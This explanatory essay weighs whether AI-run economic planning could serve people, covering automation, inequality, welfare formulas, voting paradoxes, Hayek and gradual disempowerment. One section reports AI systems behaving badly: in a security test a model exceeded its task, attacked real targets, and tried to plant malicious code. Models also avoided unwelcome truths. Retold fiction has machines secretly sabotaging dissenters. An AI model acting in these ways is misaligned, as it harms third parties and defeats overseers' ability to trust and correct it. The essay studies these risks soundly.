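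Most of the promised abundance would have to come from automation. If the high estimates are right, better allocation could make a country 1.5 times as rich, but to become ten times as rich it would still need a 6.7-fold gain from technology and investment. At 2 per cent growth, better allocation would shorten the time needed for the tenfold increase from 116 years to 96. A robot that lays bricks is useful under either system, so it matters more whether planning would speed up automation or slow it down. Some Chinese Marxists expect the state to keep automating after private investors lose interest, while Hayek's followers expect a planner to discover less.

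### Energy, land and the votes on data centres

People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If output grew by 18 per cent a year and each unit of it took as much energy as today, people would need all that sunlight within 53 years. At 2 per cent growth, it would take about 440 years. Output can also grow through better medicines or software, which need little extra energy, so this limits physical goods more than welfare. But growth of 18 per cent a year could not last long unless each unit of output took less energy.

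Conflicts over land and electricity have already begun. In November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, the buildings that house AI's computers (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). They sided against the data centres in 40 of them (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). Voters worried about energy bills, land use and local control (Betz, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, 2026), as well as pollution (Mahoney, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, 2026). In Texas, they were also angry about public money. The state's tax break for data centres is projected to cost almost $3.3 billion (Ruddock, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, 2026).

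These voters were not necessarily rejecting abundance. If a data centre is worth $50 million a year to users all over the country but costs each of a town's 10,000 residents $1,000, the country gains $40 million and the residents are still right to vote no. Paying each of them $1,500 would leave both sides better off. A planner or a company could offer that payment, but either would have to deal with towns that exaggerate the harm to get more. A planner could also overrule the town, which would produce more computing at the residents' expense.

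### Positional goods

The economist Fred Hirsch argued in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) that growth can't satisfy everyone's wish for what he called positional goods. The value of some of these goods depends on having more or better than other people, just as standing on tiptoe in a crowd doesn't help you see better if everyone does it. Others, such as quiet beaches, have a supply that can't grow.

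Suppose a hundred families bid for ten houses on the best beach, and the tenth-richest can pay £1 million. If all their incomes rise tenfold, the price rises roughly tenfold and the same ten families get the houses. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell expects the super-rich of an automated economy to bid up the most beautiful beach, while ordinary houses lose value. As food and clothes get cheaper, people can also spend more of their income on competing for such places, so the competition may get fiercer.

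A planner can't create more beaches but could share them differently, for example by giving 520 families a week each in the ten houses every year. That would satisfy people who want to swim, but not people who want an address that others can't have. A planner could also discourage wasteful competition. If two pupils each pay £1,000 for tutoring to win the same university place, their chances may be no better than before. A tax on tutoring could save them both the money, though it would be a mistake if the tutoring also taught them something useful. Governments in market economies can already use lotteries and taxes for these purposes.

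### Would abundance replace planning, or markets?

Supporters of markets can argue that abundance would leave a planner with little to do. Planning is supposed to prevent waste, and waste matters less when goods are cheap. If robots could make steel for almost nothing, engineers could choose either of the two footbridge designs without worrying about the value of steel.

The opposite argument is that abundance would leave little need for markets. Jackson, who describes himself as a believer in capitalism, writes that people need to exchange goods only when goods are scarce, so money might become superfluous if food and medicine were nearly free. He notes that Marx also postponed distribution according to need until production had grown enormously. Elon Musk has predicted a "universal high income" and said currency will eventually become irrelevant. Aaron Bastani made a socialist version of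 the argument in *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019). He thinks technology is driving the cost of many goods towards zero, and that companies can then profit only by keeping those goods artificially scarce.

Recorded music supports part of Bastani's point. Suppose a song costs £12,000 to record and nothing to copy. Half of its 10,000 potential listeners would pay up to £4, and the rest up to £1. At £4, the record company earns £20,000, but 5,000 people go without a song that would cost nothing to give them. At £1, everyone gets the song, but the company earns only £10,000 and can't cover the recording. A public fund could pay the £12,000 and give the song away, but somebody would still face the problem of discovery in deciding which songs to record.

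Both arguments are correct for goods that are free. When the planner's best plan left labour idle, an extra hour had a shadow price of zero, and nobody needs a market or a plan to ration that. But goods become free one at a time, if at all, and cheap goods are not free. If electricity cost a tenth as much, people might heat outdoor pools and train larger AI models until it was scarce again. Somebody would still have to allocate land, beach houses and a good surgeon's time. Abundance therefore makes the choice between markets and planning less important for goods like bread, but perhaps more important for the things people will then care about most.

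### Who receives the goods when few people earn wages

An economy can produce enough for everyone and still leave some people with nothing. Most adults now get their share mainly through wages, and automation could weaken that link. Companies still need workers' savings as well as their work, because savings pay for investment. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) examines when this need would end.

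Suppose total income is 100 and further automation requires an investment of 18 a year. Workers earn 50 and save 10% of it, while the owners of machines and AI earn 50 and save 30%. The owners save 15, so they need another 3 from workers' savings. Once the owners earn 60, they save 18 and can fund the automation themselves. Edhan and Hellman call this point breakaway. In their model, automation that shifts enough income to the owners can bring breakaway closer even if it lowers total output.

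Wage statistics might hide the change. If 100 people earn £40,000 each and automation leaves 20 people earning £60,000 each, average pay in the remaining jobs rises by half while total wages fall from £4 million to £1.2 million. Edhan and Hellman also find conditions under which labour income stays important, so wages don't have to collapse in the model.

Trammell thinks wages will collapse as a share of income once machines can do everything that workers do. Until then, he thinks their share could rise. If people own all the oases in a desert and keep digging more, water becomes so cheap that they earn less in total. Owners of AI could similarly compete their own profits away while human work remains scarce. But when robots can replace workers everywhere, more robots no longer raise wages, and nearly all income goes to whoever owns capital.

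Ownership is very unequal. The Gini coefficient is 0 when everybody has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. According to Trammell, it is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The highest figure on record for any country's income is 0.63. Richer people also tend to save more and earn higher returns. If one family starts with ten times another's wealth, and its wealth grows by 5 per cent a year while the other's grows by 3, it has 26 times as much after fifty years. Trammell concludes that only a global, steeply progressive tax on capital could prevent extreme inequality. The economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expect less change, but they predict that if AI advances rapidly, the richest tenth of Americans will own 80 per cent of the country's wealth in 2050.

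Governments could spread the income in several ways.

| | What people receive | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public ownership | Payments or free services from assets the state owns | Governments can keep the money or protect their own firms |
| Basic income | A regular payment from taxes | A later government can cut it |
| Shares in capital | Their own shares in companies | People can sell them, and ownership becomes concentrated again |

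A basic income needs a source of tax revenue, such as profits from AI. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) calculates that these profits could pay for a basic income worth 11 per cent of national output if AI became five to six times as productive as existing automation. The profits would have to equal 73 per cent of national output if the public received 15 per cent of them, but only a third if it received 33 per cent. In the United States today, 11 per cent of output would be about $10,000 a year for each person. That would not make people rich, but the payment would grow with the economy.

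Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, find that taxes on wages would raise less and less as automation spreads. They would have governments first rely more on consumption taxes. If AI systems later used most of the economy's resources, governments would have to tax the AI capital directly, and in a simple model the best rate is about 4 per cent a year. If AI capital worth 1,000 grows by 10 per cent a year before tax, a 4 per cent tax yields 40 in the first year and an 8 per cent tax yields 80. But the lower tax leaves more capital to grow, so it yields more each year after about 18 years. People who need the money now may reasonably prefer the higher tax.

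Korinek and Lockwood recommend spreading ownership before wages fall, because nobody knows how much AI will earn or when. A government could set up a national investment fund, give every citizen shares, or ask AI companies to promise part of any exceptional profits. Individual shares give people the most independence, but people may sell them. If one in twenty of the remaining owners sells each year, only 36 per cent will still have their shares after twenty years. A rule against selling would prevent this, but the shares would then work much like a basic income whose size depends on profits.

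Public ownership doesn't require central planning, because a national fund could own a third of every large company and leave the companies to compete. A central planner that owned every robot would still have to decide how much each person gets, and people without wages or property would depend on that decision for everything they have.

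## What makes a planner benevolent

A planner that owned every robot could make everyone comfortable and still treat them badly, for instance by giving them what it thought they should want. Nobody can call it benevolent without some account of what is good for people.

Economists who defend markets mostly do without an explicit formula for welfare. Parson explains that they assume people's choices show what is good for them, and that they judge outcomes by Pareto efficiency, so they never have to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. He thinks Max, his imaginary AI, could perhaps do the same if it only corrected prices for things like pollution and monopoly. But Max would need a formula if it treated poor buyers differently from rich ones.

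### What is good for one person

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, philosophers usually identify a person's good with pleasure, with fulfilled desires, or with a list of things that are good for people whether or not they want them. Pleasure alone is a risky goal for a powerful planner, because the planner might maximize it by attaching everybody to a machine that gives them enjoyable experiences. A planner that aims to fulfill desires could go by the choices people actually make, or by the preferences they would hold after thinking carefully. Whatever its goal, a planner could also treat people's rights as limits on how it pursues that goal.

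| What guides the planner | The addict | The child | The person who wants to be left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied choices | Supplies the drug | Supplies sweets and no school | Leaves her alone |
| Considered preferences | Helps him stop, if he wants that on reflection | Has little to go on | Leaves her alone, if she wants that on reflection |
| Objective goods | Makes him stop | Feeds, teaches and protects her | Presses company on her, if friendship is on the list |
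| Rights as limits | May not force treatment on him | May not mistreat her, but could teach her almost anything | Must leave her alone |

Parson thinks a state should generally assume people know what they value, because the alternative is to assume someone else knows better. But he says this assumption is obviously false in many cases. People take addictive drugs and save too little for retirement, and many businesses profit from their impulses. A planner that judged itself by sales would count all this as success.

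In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) imagines a drug that is neither pleasant nor painful but leaves a person with an extremely strong desire for another dose every morning, and the supply never runs out. If each dose fulfils a desire worth 5 points, and the person's lasting wish not to be an addict is worth 1,000, the doses outweigh that wish after 200 mornings. A planner that added up fulfilled desires would therefore have a reason to addict everyone. More generally, it could raise its total by giving people strong desires that take few resources to satisfy.

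A planner could ignore desires that people would rather not have. Parfit rejects this because someone in agony would also rather not have the desire for the pain to stop, so the planner would ignore the pain. He favors counting only people's preferences about their whole lives, or about large parts of them. An addict would rather not be addicted, so satisfying the daily desire for the drug doesn't count as a benefit.

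Parson similarly wants Max to work with a model of each person's considered interests. A personal AI assistant would learn these from its owner and pass on only what Max needs. Max might raise the price of a drinker's next glass and put the extra money towards his future medical care. The drinker could still buy it, though Parson accepts that control over prices can be a substantial power over people.

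Considered preferences are less helpful when the planner's own decision shapes them. In Parfit's example, he could spend an evening at a party or at home reading *King Lear*, and he would never regret either choice. If a planner chose for him and later asked whether it had chosen well, he would say yes either way. The difficulty is more serious for a child. A girl who grows up as a violinist may be glad of it, but she might have been equally glad to grow up as a farmer. Parfit would compare how strongly she would prefer each life, but the planner can observe only the life she ends up living.

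For children, a planner seems to need some list of objective goods, such as health, affection and the ability to read. Some philosophers think children need a separate theory of well-being anyway. For adults, such a list is more dangerous. Parfit discusses the philosopher John Rawls's example of a man who prefers counting blades of grass to doing useful mathematics. A planner with knowledge and achievement on its list would conclude that he is wasting his life. The planner may be correct, but that doesn't entitle it to stop him, and a right to choose his own occupation would prevent it from doing so.

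Rights alone don't give the planner a goal, since it could avoid interfering with anybody by doing nothing. The most defensible approach seems to be to follow adults' considered preferences and secure basic goods for children, while respecting the rights of both. Addiction remains a hard case, because a right to refuse treatment also protects a refusal that is a symptom of the addiction.

### Adding up different people's welfare

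Parson would have Max calculate a weighted sum of everyone's welfare. He suggests that four numbers could come close to defining the formula: how much extra weight the worse-off get, how much less the future counts than the present, how strongly to avoid risks, and how much material consumption matters compared with things like a clean environment.

Small changes in the weights a planner gives to poorer people and to the future can have large effects. Suppose the planner counts an extra pound as worth 2^η times as much to one person as to another with twice the income. If η is 1, it will take up to £2 from the richer person to give the poorer one £1. If η is 2, it will take up to £4. The weight on the future matters even more. With a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, the planner counts a loss of 1,000 in a hundred years as a loss of 370 today. At 4 per cent, the same loss counts as only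 20.

Such a sum requires a measure of each person's welfare that the planner can compare with everyone else's. A planner might instead ask people to rank the options, which avoids measuring welfare. For example, three voters might have to choose between more homes, more clinics and a shorter working week.

- Voter 1 prefers homes to clinics, and clinics to a shorter week.
- Voter 2 prefers clinics to a shorter week, and a shorter week to homes.
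- Voter 3 prefers a shorter week to homes, and homes to clinics.

Homes beat clinics by two votes to one, and clinics beat the shorter week by two to one. But the shorter week beats homes by two to one, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this is not just a defect of majority voting. With at least two voters and three options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective one can meet all of these conditions:

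1. Whatever rankings the voters have, the rule produces a complete collective ranking without circles.
2. If everybody prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
3. The collective order of any two options depends only on how the voters rank those two.
4. No voter is a dictator, whose preference between any two options always prevails.

Arrow assumed that the rule uses only voters' rankings of the options. If the planner can measure how much welfare each voter would get from each option, the rule can use that information too.

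| | Homes | Clinics | Shorter week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Voter 3 | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| Total | 19 | 18 | 14 |
| Lowest | 1 | 5 | 0 |

The rankings are the same as before, but the totals don't produce a cycle, and homes come first. But the planner must be able to compare one person's points with another's. If voter 2 uses a cautious scale and her points should count double, clinics win by 24 to 20. The economist Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's result still holds when the planner knows how strongly each person feels, unless the planner can also compare those strengths between people.

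An AI with medical records and years of conversation with voter 2 might get better at judging whether her points are too low. But however much data it had about the three voters, it would still have to make a moral choice between the largest total, which favours homes, and the best result for the worst-off person, which favours clinics.

### Goals that leave something out

A planner's formula can also be sensible but omit something people care about. Suppose the planner has 16 units of resources to divide between consumer goods (a) and time with family and friends (b). People's welfare is √a + √b, but the planner has data only on a.

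| Units for a | Units for b | What the planner measures, √a | Actual welfare, √a + √b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 1.41 | 5.16 |
| 8 | 8 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| 12 | 4 | 3.46 | 5.46 |
| 16 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The planner spends everything on a and gets a welfare of 4, when an even split would give 5.66. Its measure looked reliable at first because welfare rose with a between the first row and the second. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down once officials use them for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law as "a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target."

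The damage depends on how capable the planner is. A planner that started from the first row and could move only six units would stop at the best possible allocation by accident. A more powerful planner with the same formula would continue to the last row. Nobody in this example lies or cheats, so honest managers and perfect computation would not help.

A limit can help even when the planner can't measure what the limit protects. If a law reserved at least 4 units for b, the planner would stop at the third row, only about 0.2 points below the best allocation. This is a practical reason, besides any moral one, for rights to leisure, privacy or family life. But people have to know roughly what the formula leaves out before they can protect it.

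### The goals an AI system really has

Even a perfect formula would not guarantee a benevolent planner, because an AI system can give the right answers about its goals and still act differently. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could break into a simulated network. The testers had given the model internet access, and the safeguards that normally restrict hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into a real software project, although AISI (2026) reported that no harm resulted.

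AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model frequently attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It also often decided, for bad reasons, that its targets were only part of the test. Models from other companies gave similar results.

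A hacking test without the usual safeguards shows that asking an AI planner about its values is a poor way to check them, though it can't show how often the planner would misbehave. Engineers would have to watch what it does in realistic situations. As Järviniemi and colleagues recommend, they should also take bad behaviour seriously when the system appears to believe it is in a simulation.

Other research suggests that models have preferences their developers did not intend. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out the ones they chose. The models tended to avoid tedious work, and they strongly avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. The researchers estimated that a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one about one time in seven. More capable models had stronger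 and more consistent preferences, and training aims did not easily explain many of them.

These were choices between small tasks, so they don't show what a model would choose for a whole society. Still, a planner that avoided unwelcome truths might not check whether a popular housing programme was failing.

An AI planner's preferences are difficult to measure. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) compared the values that 24 models endorsed in general with the choices they made in described dilemmas. When one model had to pick a side every time, the correlation was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "depends" or "equal" to the general questions. When models could also give these answers in the dilemmas, the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below. Reminding models of their stated values did not reliably make their choices more consistent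 with those values. A single score for how well an AI planner follows its stated values could therefore be very misleading.

An older experiment, *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025), had each of 20 models directly allocate tasks among twelve smaller AI systems. It treated each task as a benefit to the system that received it, and scored each model by multiplying a measure of equality by the return on the work.

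| Who allocated the tasks | Equality (1 is perfect) | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-scoring model, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.59 | 54 | 30.1 |
| Worst-scoring model, GPT-5 | 0.42 | 44 | 18.0 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 34 | 27.6 |
| Rule favouring the best performers | 0.25 | 122 | 31.2 |
| Rule favouring whoever had the fewest tasks | 0.96 | 39 | 36.5 |

Shi and colleagues concluded that most models put output ahead of equality. But a simple rule got about twice the return of any model, so the models may have achieved neither goal well. Fifteen of the 20 models scored below random choice. Threats and temptations in the instructions pushed them towards more equal allocations. Current models are much more capable and might do better, but that would not show whether equality multiplied by output is the right goal.

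### Who sets the goal

Experts can estimate how many asthma attacks a power station causes, but they can't use that expertise to determine how many attacks a warmer home is worth. Parson would let a legislature set Max's four numbers, or leave them to election campaigns or juries of randomly selected citizens. He would also accept an expert agency setting them if the legislature told it what to aim for.

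Parson's biggest worry is that somebody will capture Max's goal. Anyone who could shift it slightly in their own favour might gain enormous wealth, and Max's appearance of neutrality could hide what they had done. Four public numbers offer some protection because none can single out a particular company. But many technical steps separate those numbers from the tax on a litre of solvent, and Parson admits that people could quietly interfere with those steps.

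Markets avoid some of these decisions. People who like different coats can buy different ones, so nobody needs a collective ranking of coats, and Arrow's theorem doesn't apply. However, markets give more weight to the wishes of people with more money, and people who share a river can't each choose how clean it should be. A planner could leave coats to individual choice and ask for collective decisions only about shared things and the distribution of income.

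In *Towards a New Socialism*, Cockshott and Cottrell proposed putting some of those decisions to a vote. Citizens would decide the main choices in the plan, such as how much of society's working time goes to health, education and investment. This would give people a direct say, but whoever organises the votes also has power. In the example with three voters, suppose the planner holds one vote between two options and then a second between the winner and the third option.

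| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes or clinics | Homes | Homes or shorter week | Shorter week |
| Clinics or shorter week | Clinics | Clinics or homes | Homes |
| Shorter week or homes | Shorter week | Shorter week or clinics | Clinics |

A planner that can predict how people will vote could get any of the three results by choosing the order of the votes. An independent body would therefore have to set the agenda and probably draft some of the plans.

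Votes on a single number are safer. If three people want health to receive 10, 12 and 20 per cent of working time, and each prefers figures closer to their own, 12 beats every other figure in a majority vote. Taking the middle answer also gives nobody a reason to exaggerate. If the planner took the average instead, the third voter could claim to want 38 per cent and move the result from 14 to their preferred 20. This supports Parson's four numbers, at least where people's views on one don't depend on the others.

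### Several goals at once

The social theorist Aaron Benanav doubts that an economy should maximise any single thing. He criticises capitalism for maximising profit and Soviet-style socialism for maximising output. He wants people to treat care, free time, the quality of work and the environment as separate goals, and to keep renegotiating the balance between them. Evgeny Morozov's essay *Socialism After AI*, in The Ideas Letter, summarises his proposal.

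Everyone would receive non-tradable credits for personal consumption. Firms would use a second currency, "points", for production and investment. Democratically run Investment Boards would distribute points among projects, and an open statistical system called the Data Matrix would show the consequences of different choices. Firms would still compete, but they could not keep their profits to invest as they liked.

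Planners who refuse to combine the goals into one index still have to compare them. As in Neurath's scheme, avoiding waste would require a roughly common rate of exchange, this time between care and emissions. The Data Matrix could help the boards notice if one region gives up 10 hours of care work to prevent a tonne of emissions while another could do it by giving up 2.

The boards would also have to stop firms from counting on a rescue, the problem Kornai described. *The socialist who knew too much* (2026), a newsletter from the free-market group FEE, raises this problem about a related proposal by the sociologist Vivek Chibber to have public banks direct investment. Benanav's firms would have real budget limits and could go into receivership, but the boards would have to enforce this against voters who stood to lose their jobs.

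Morozov objects that people don't form their values first and then apply them to production. Nobody voted to make talking to chatbots part of everyday life, and people are working out what chatbots mean for teaching or friendship while using them. He would rather have many cities, cooperatives and artists' networks build their own AI systems and find out what they value by living with them.

Benanav replies that his framework already lets values change as societies act and see the consequences. Morozov answers in *The Socialist Charcuterie Board* that Benanav's original essays never explain how. He says that values in those essays come mostly from a publicly funded "Free Sector" of artists and associations, and that the boards then apply these values to production. He finds no way for experience in production to change the values.

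He has identified a real gap, but it seems possible to fill. A board could fund a new kind of care home for five years and then ask the nurses and residents what the board should have been measuring. The harder problem is that five years of using a technology may change people so much that they approve of it whatever it has done to them, much as Parfit would have approved of either evening. John Stuart Mill thought the best judges of two pleasures were people who had experienced both. By the same reasoning, a planner should let towns live differently and give particular weight to the views of people who have moved between them.

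An AI planner makes Morozov's objection more pressing because it could shape people's values on purpose. If its goal is to satisfy voters, changing what they want may be easier than building more homes.

### Well-meaning machines that people can't check

In Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four Machines coordinate the world economy and must not harm humanity or let it come to harm. The world's leader, Stephen Byerley, notices small failures, including surplus steel and a canal behind schedule, and asks the robot psychologist Susan Calvin to explain them. She concludes that the Machines are causing the failures deliberately to remove members of a movement opposed to them from influential jobs. The Machines think humanity needs them, and they keep their actions secret because the truth would upset people.

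Calvin finds this reassuring, but Byerley has little evidence that she is right. He would also see surplus steel and a late canal if the Machines were faulty, or if their only goal were to stay in charge. She rejects these explanations because she trusts the rule that the engineers built into the Machines. Experiments like AISI's are a reason not to trust a real system in the same way. Even if she is right, the Machines are ruining people's careers because they opposed the Machines, which a right to dissent would forbid.

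In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, the first of which appeared in 1987, superintelligent Minds run a civilisation without money or poverty, and people live more or less as they like. In a 1994 essay about the novels, Banks argued that a planned economy can be more productive and morally better than one left to market forces. The Culture accommodates people who want to be left alone, and most Minds think it disgraceful to read people's thoughts without permission.

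The Culture's citizens vote on important questions, and when a majority chose war, a large group that disagreed broke away. But no human can follow a Mind's reasoning or force it to accept the result of a vote. In *Excession* (1996), some Minds secretly manoeuvre another civilisation into a war because they think it is for the best. The citizens are free to vote, dissent and leave only because the Minds continue to respect that freedom.

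## From economic planning to total control

In the Culture, people's freedom depends on the goodwill of their planners. Friedrich Hayek thought this would be true in any planned economy, and he did not expect the goodwill to last. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he argued that central planning leads to dictatorship even when sincere democrats introduce it. Better computers don't remove this objection, because it is about power rather than efficiency. Parson likewise distinguishes the objection that planners are incompetent, which depends on the state of technology, from the objection that they take away people's liberty, which doesn't.

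### Hayek's argument

1. To direct a whole economy by one plan, the planner needs a ranking of goals complete enough to settle every choice between them.
2. People don't share such a ranking, and the more questions the plan covers, the less they agree.
3. A parliament therefore can't agree on a plan, so it hands the task to experts or to a leader, who impose a ranking of their own.
4. Whoever controls all the means of production decides which of everybody's goals succeed.
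5. Open doubt weakens support for the plan, so the planner silences people who object.

The third premise can hold even if everyone in parliament wants a plan. Suppose 33 members want a plan built around housing, 33 around heavy industry and 33 around farming, and each would rather have no plan than either of the other two. Every plan then loses to no plan by 66 votes to 33. Hayek compared this to people committing themselves to a journey together without agreeing on where to go. He thought voting on the plan clause by clause would not help, because the parts have to fit together. For example, if members voted for more houses and less steel, builders could run out of girders.

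Computers weaken this premise a little. A program could recalculate the whole plan after every amendment, so members could bargain over workable plans, and citizens could vote on a few main numbers. But somebody would still have to make the thousands of choices those numbers leave open.

The fourth premise is the strongest. In a market, a person refused by one seller can try another. Hayek wrote that an authority directing all production would be "the most powerful monopolist conceivable". He thought letting people spend their wages as they liked would make little difference, because the authority would still choose what the shops sold and at what price. Planning would also limit people's choice of work. A keen but unpromising applicant can now offer to start on low pay and prove herself, but if the planner fixes the pay and selects people by a standard test, her keenness counts for little.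 Hayek quotes Leon Trotsky's remark that where the state is the only employer, the old rule that those who do not work shall not eat has become "who does not obey shall not eat".

Hayek expected planners to sort people into a few standard categories, since nobody could take account of millions of individual wishes. An AI planner might be able to, for example by finding irregular hours for somebody who hates routine. But the same ability would worsen another problem Hayek raised, the planner's power to discriminate, because the AI could also give one particular person worse work and more expensive food than her neighbours.

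He thought a rich society could guarantee everybody enough food, shelter and clothing, and help to organise insurance against illness, without endangering freedom. But he opposed guaranteeing each person a particular income. If a weaver earns the same whether or not anybody wants her cloth, she can no longer judge from her pay when to change jobs, so somebody has to order her to. A basic income is therefore compatible with his argument.

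### Democracies that planned

Britain gave its planners enormous powers during the Second World War. In May 1940 Parliament put everybody's labour and property at the government's disposal. From 1941 many workers could not leave essential jobs without permission, and from late 1943 the government drew lots to send one conscript in ten to work in the coal mines. It also detained people without trial, while the United States interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent. Liberty suffered, but British voters could still remove their government and did so in the 1945 election.

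Hayek could accept all this because he thought war was different from economic planning. A general has one aim, he wrote, whereas a planner has to choose between the conflicting needs of different people.

The years after the war are a better test. The Labour Party that took power in Britain in 1945 was full of socialists who wanted many of the policies Hayek had condemned, according to the Dallas Fed (1999). The government nationalised about a fifth of the economy and kept rationing. In 1947 it took the power to direct workers into jobs in peacetime. But it rarely used that power and gave it up in 1950, and it left office after losing the 1951 election.

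Some of Hayek's specific warnings have also held up poorly. He reported that thoughtful people on the Continent saw state control of foreign currency as the decisive step towards totalitarianism, since it lets officials decide who may travel or buy foreign books. Britain had such controls from 1939 to 1979 without becoming totalitarian. Hayek also thought that a state which directly controlled more than half of the national income, as Germany's did in 1928, indirectly controlled almost everything. French government spending now exceeds half of GDP and France is still a democracy, though much of that money goes on pensions that people spend as they please.

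In a 1956 foreword, Hayek answered that he feared a slow change in people's character, which might take generations. That may be true, but it makes his claim very hard to test, because he could say of any planned democracy that not enough time had passed.

Britain left most of its economy to markets, so its experience shows only that partial planning need not lead to dictatorship. Nearly all the countries that planned much more of their economies were one-party states, but their history doesn't fit Hayek's sequence either. The Bolsheviks took power in 1917 and began comprehensive planning in 1928, so in the Soviet Union the dictatorship came first. No free country has replaced nearly all its markets, so there is no direct evidence of whether one that did would stay free.

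### Dictators who liked markets

Augusto Pinochet's government in Chile freed prices and sold state companies while its police and soldiers killed more than 3,000 people. Singapore has combined open markets with rule by a single party since independence. These cases show that markets are not enough to make people free. They are consistent with Hayek's argument that freedom needs markets, and he accepted that people have often had more cultural freedom under an autocrat than in some democracies.

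A country that was politically free without markets would refute the Hayek-Friedman hypothesis that political freedom requires economic freedom. Milton Friedman wrote, in a passage quoted by Gwartney and Lawson, that he knew of no such society at any time or place. Lawson and Clark tested the hypothesis in *Examining the Hayek-Friedman hypothesis on economic and political freedom* (2010), using data on up to 123 countries going back to 1970. They found relatively few cases of high political freedom with low economic freedom, and concluded that the hypothesis holds up fairly well.

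The pattern has other possible explanations. *Regime Stability and Economic Freedom* (2015) lists ways political freedom may produce economic freedom. For instance, rulers who compete for votes may adopt rules that benefit more people. If voters in every democracy happened to prefer markets, the data would contain no planned democracies, even if planning would not have harmed democracy.

Kapás and Czeglédi defend a weaker claim, that economic freedom helps keep political freedom stable in societies that already have open competition for wealth and power. They do not apply it to societies where a small elite controls access to both. This claim is easier to reconcile with Chile and Singapore, but it still implies that a democracy could make its political freedom less stable by handing its economy to a planner.

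### What AI adds to a planner's power

A planner that knows how much bread, electricity and transport each household uses can plan supplies well. It can also use this data to work out things that the police of a one-party state would once have needed informers to learn, such as who has visitors, who has stopped going to work and which twelve people travel to the same flat every Tuesday.

For many purposes, though, a planner doesn't need to know about individual households. Suppose 10,000 households eat an average of 2 loaves a day, and each household's device adds a random number to its figure before sending it, typically about 3 up or down. A report of 5 loaves then reveals almost nothing about the family that sent it. But the random numbers mostly cancel out, so the town's total of 20,000 is off by only about

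3 × √10,000 = 300 loaves

or 1.5 per cent. The bakeries can work with that. The method fails where the planner has to deal with individuals, for example to charge a drinker more for his next glass or to check whether a factory has lied about its steel. The more finely a planner adjusts its decisions to each person, the more it has to know about that person.

AI could also replace the people who enforce decisions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that even totalitarian governments have needed human police and soldiers, who can refuse orders. In August 1991 Soviet special forces would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. If an illegal order requires 200 officials, and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of refusing or telling a newspaper, the chance that at least one does so is

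1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

If 200 copies of one AI model do the work instead, and they all judge alike, the chance that any of them refuses an illegal order is 2 per cent. Engineers could raise it by training the model to refuse such orders, and the model might then be more reliable than any official. But anyone who can retrain the model can undo this in all 200 copies at once.

### Rulers who no longer need people

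Kulveit and colleagues think governments serve their citizens partly because they depend on them. States need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so they have had reasons to build schools and concede rights. Kulveit and colleagues count investment in education by autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan among the reasons both countries later became democracies.

Automation could remove a selfish ruler's reason to pay for schooling. In a simple example, schooling costs 4 per person and raises each person's output by 20. With a 30 per cent tax, the ruler gets back 6, so he pays for the school. Once AI does most of the work, schooling raises a person's output by only 5. The ruler would then get back 1.5, less than the schooling costs, so he closes the school.

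Some states, which political scientists call rentier states, already get most of their revenue from oil and need little tax from their people. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that governments respond less to citizens whose money they don't need. Norway is a partial counterexample, because it was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. But Norway still needs its people's work, and a state whose machines did all the work would be a more extreme case than any on record.

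People could lose influence without a coup or a malicious AI. Companies hand decisions to AI because their competitors have, and governments do so because other governments have. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future that might look prosperous, with low crime and good public services, while elections mattered less and less. Citizens could still vote, but officials would rely on AI to draft the laws and explain them. In the extreme version, people couldn't afford land and energy because AI-run businesses could outbid them.

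Governments could tax those businesses and share out the money, but people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on their taxes. This is the most serious problem that Kulveit and colleagues raise for a benevolent planner, because distributing the money would give it more power over people than the market had.

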